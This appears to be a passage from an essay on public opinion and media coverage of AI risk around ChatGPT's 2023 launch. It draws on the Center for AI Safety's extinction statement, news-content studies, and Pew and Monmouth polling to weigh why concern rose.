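On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said in July 2020 that the excitement about GPT-3 was excessive.

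Experts had mostly played down the Guardian's GPT-3 article, but in 2023 some of the best-known people in the field were warning of existential risk. Journalists could report these warnings as news without making the case themselves, and readers did not have to work through a long essay about scaling.

The warnings did not take over the whole debate. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They classed a risk as short-term if it was concrete and close at hand, such as biased facial recognition, and as long-term if it was hypothetical or existential. After ChatGPT's release, the number of pieces about short-term risks rose most, while the number about long-term risks rose only modestly. Over the whole period, 31 pieces were mainly about short-term risks, 11 were mainly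 about long-term risks, and 32 did not make risk a central argument.

One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces about long-term risks, and computer scientists wrote none. With so few articles, a single writer could noticeably change the result. Sweden may also differ from the United States, where most of the companies and many of the signatories were based. But the Swedish articles continue for almost five months after the extinction statement, whereas those collected by Ryazanov and colleagues stop the day after it.

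A larger international sample also suggests that existential risk remained a minority subject. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify the risks described in more than 31,000 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets put more emphasis on misuse of AI by criminals and others.

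### When concern rose

Pew's question about the growing use of AI in daily life gives the clearest record of concern before and after ChatGPT. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited. By August 2023, 52% were, and the share who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 15% to 10%. Concern then levelled off, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

The 14-point increase in eight months is far larger than any change Pew had recorded before. It coincided with mass use, heavy news coverage, GPT-4 and the public warnings, so the timing cannot show which of them was responsible. Other evidence makes some explanations less likely than others.

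Personal experience with ChatGPT probably explains little of the rise. Only 14% of American adults had tried it by March 2023. For their experience alone to produce a 14-point rise, nearly all of them would have had to change from unconcerned to concerned, but the tweets suggest that many enjoyed using it. The product's indirect effects were probably larger. It gave journalists a reason to write about AI every day, and it gave people who had never opened the website a familiar example of what AI could do. Even so, about half of the voters in an April 2023 Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

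Stronger models do not explain the later pattern well. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, and Pew found that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose to 34%, but concern stayed almost the same. Model quality was still relevant. BlenderBot 3's failure suggests that a weak chatbot would not have attracted so many users, and GPT-4 prompted the letter calling for a pause. Better models may have affected public concern mainly by making ChatGPT useful and by alarming experts.

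The warnings probably contributed, though people were already uneasy when they came. In late January 2023, two months before the open letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Some of that increase could have happened at any time in those eight years, including after GPT-3. But Pew's figures were so steady from 2021 to late 2022 that a large jump in early 2023 is at least as plausible.

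Pew's question did not cover what people were concerned about, so the rise could reflect fears about jobs, fraud, privacy, schools or human extinction, and most coverage of danger was about more immediate threats. Monmouth did ask about extinction, but people can agree that they are "somewhat worried" about a danger an interviewer describes without thinking much about it. Neither poll shows that existential risk became a leading public worry in 2023.

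### Whether ChatGPT would have succeeded in 2020

ChatGPT was a free product that people could use easily, and it arrived after COVID-19 had stopped dominating the news. GPT-3 had neither advantage, so simply comparing 2020 with 2023 cannot show which one mattered more.

The success of DALL·E and the early growth of ChatGPT suggest that an appealing product can reach millions of people without first displacing other news. The pandemic also did not stop people from adopting new technology. Zoom, the video-calling service, grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Zoom is a favorable example because it met a need that lockdowns had created, but people doing schoolwork and office work at home might well have found a use for ChatGPT too.

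If a chatbot had been released in April 2020, the pandemic might have done more to delay warnings about it than to prevent people from using it. In early 2023, television stations had time for almost daily stories about chatbots, and newspapers gave prominent coverage to the open letter and Hinton's departure from Google. In April 2020, those stories would have competed with news of overcrowded hospitals and a collapsing economy.
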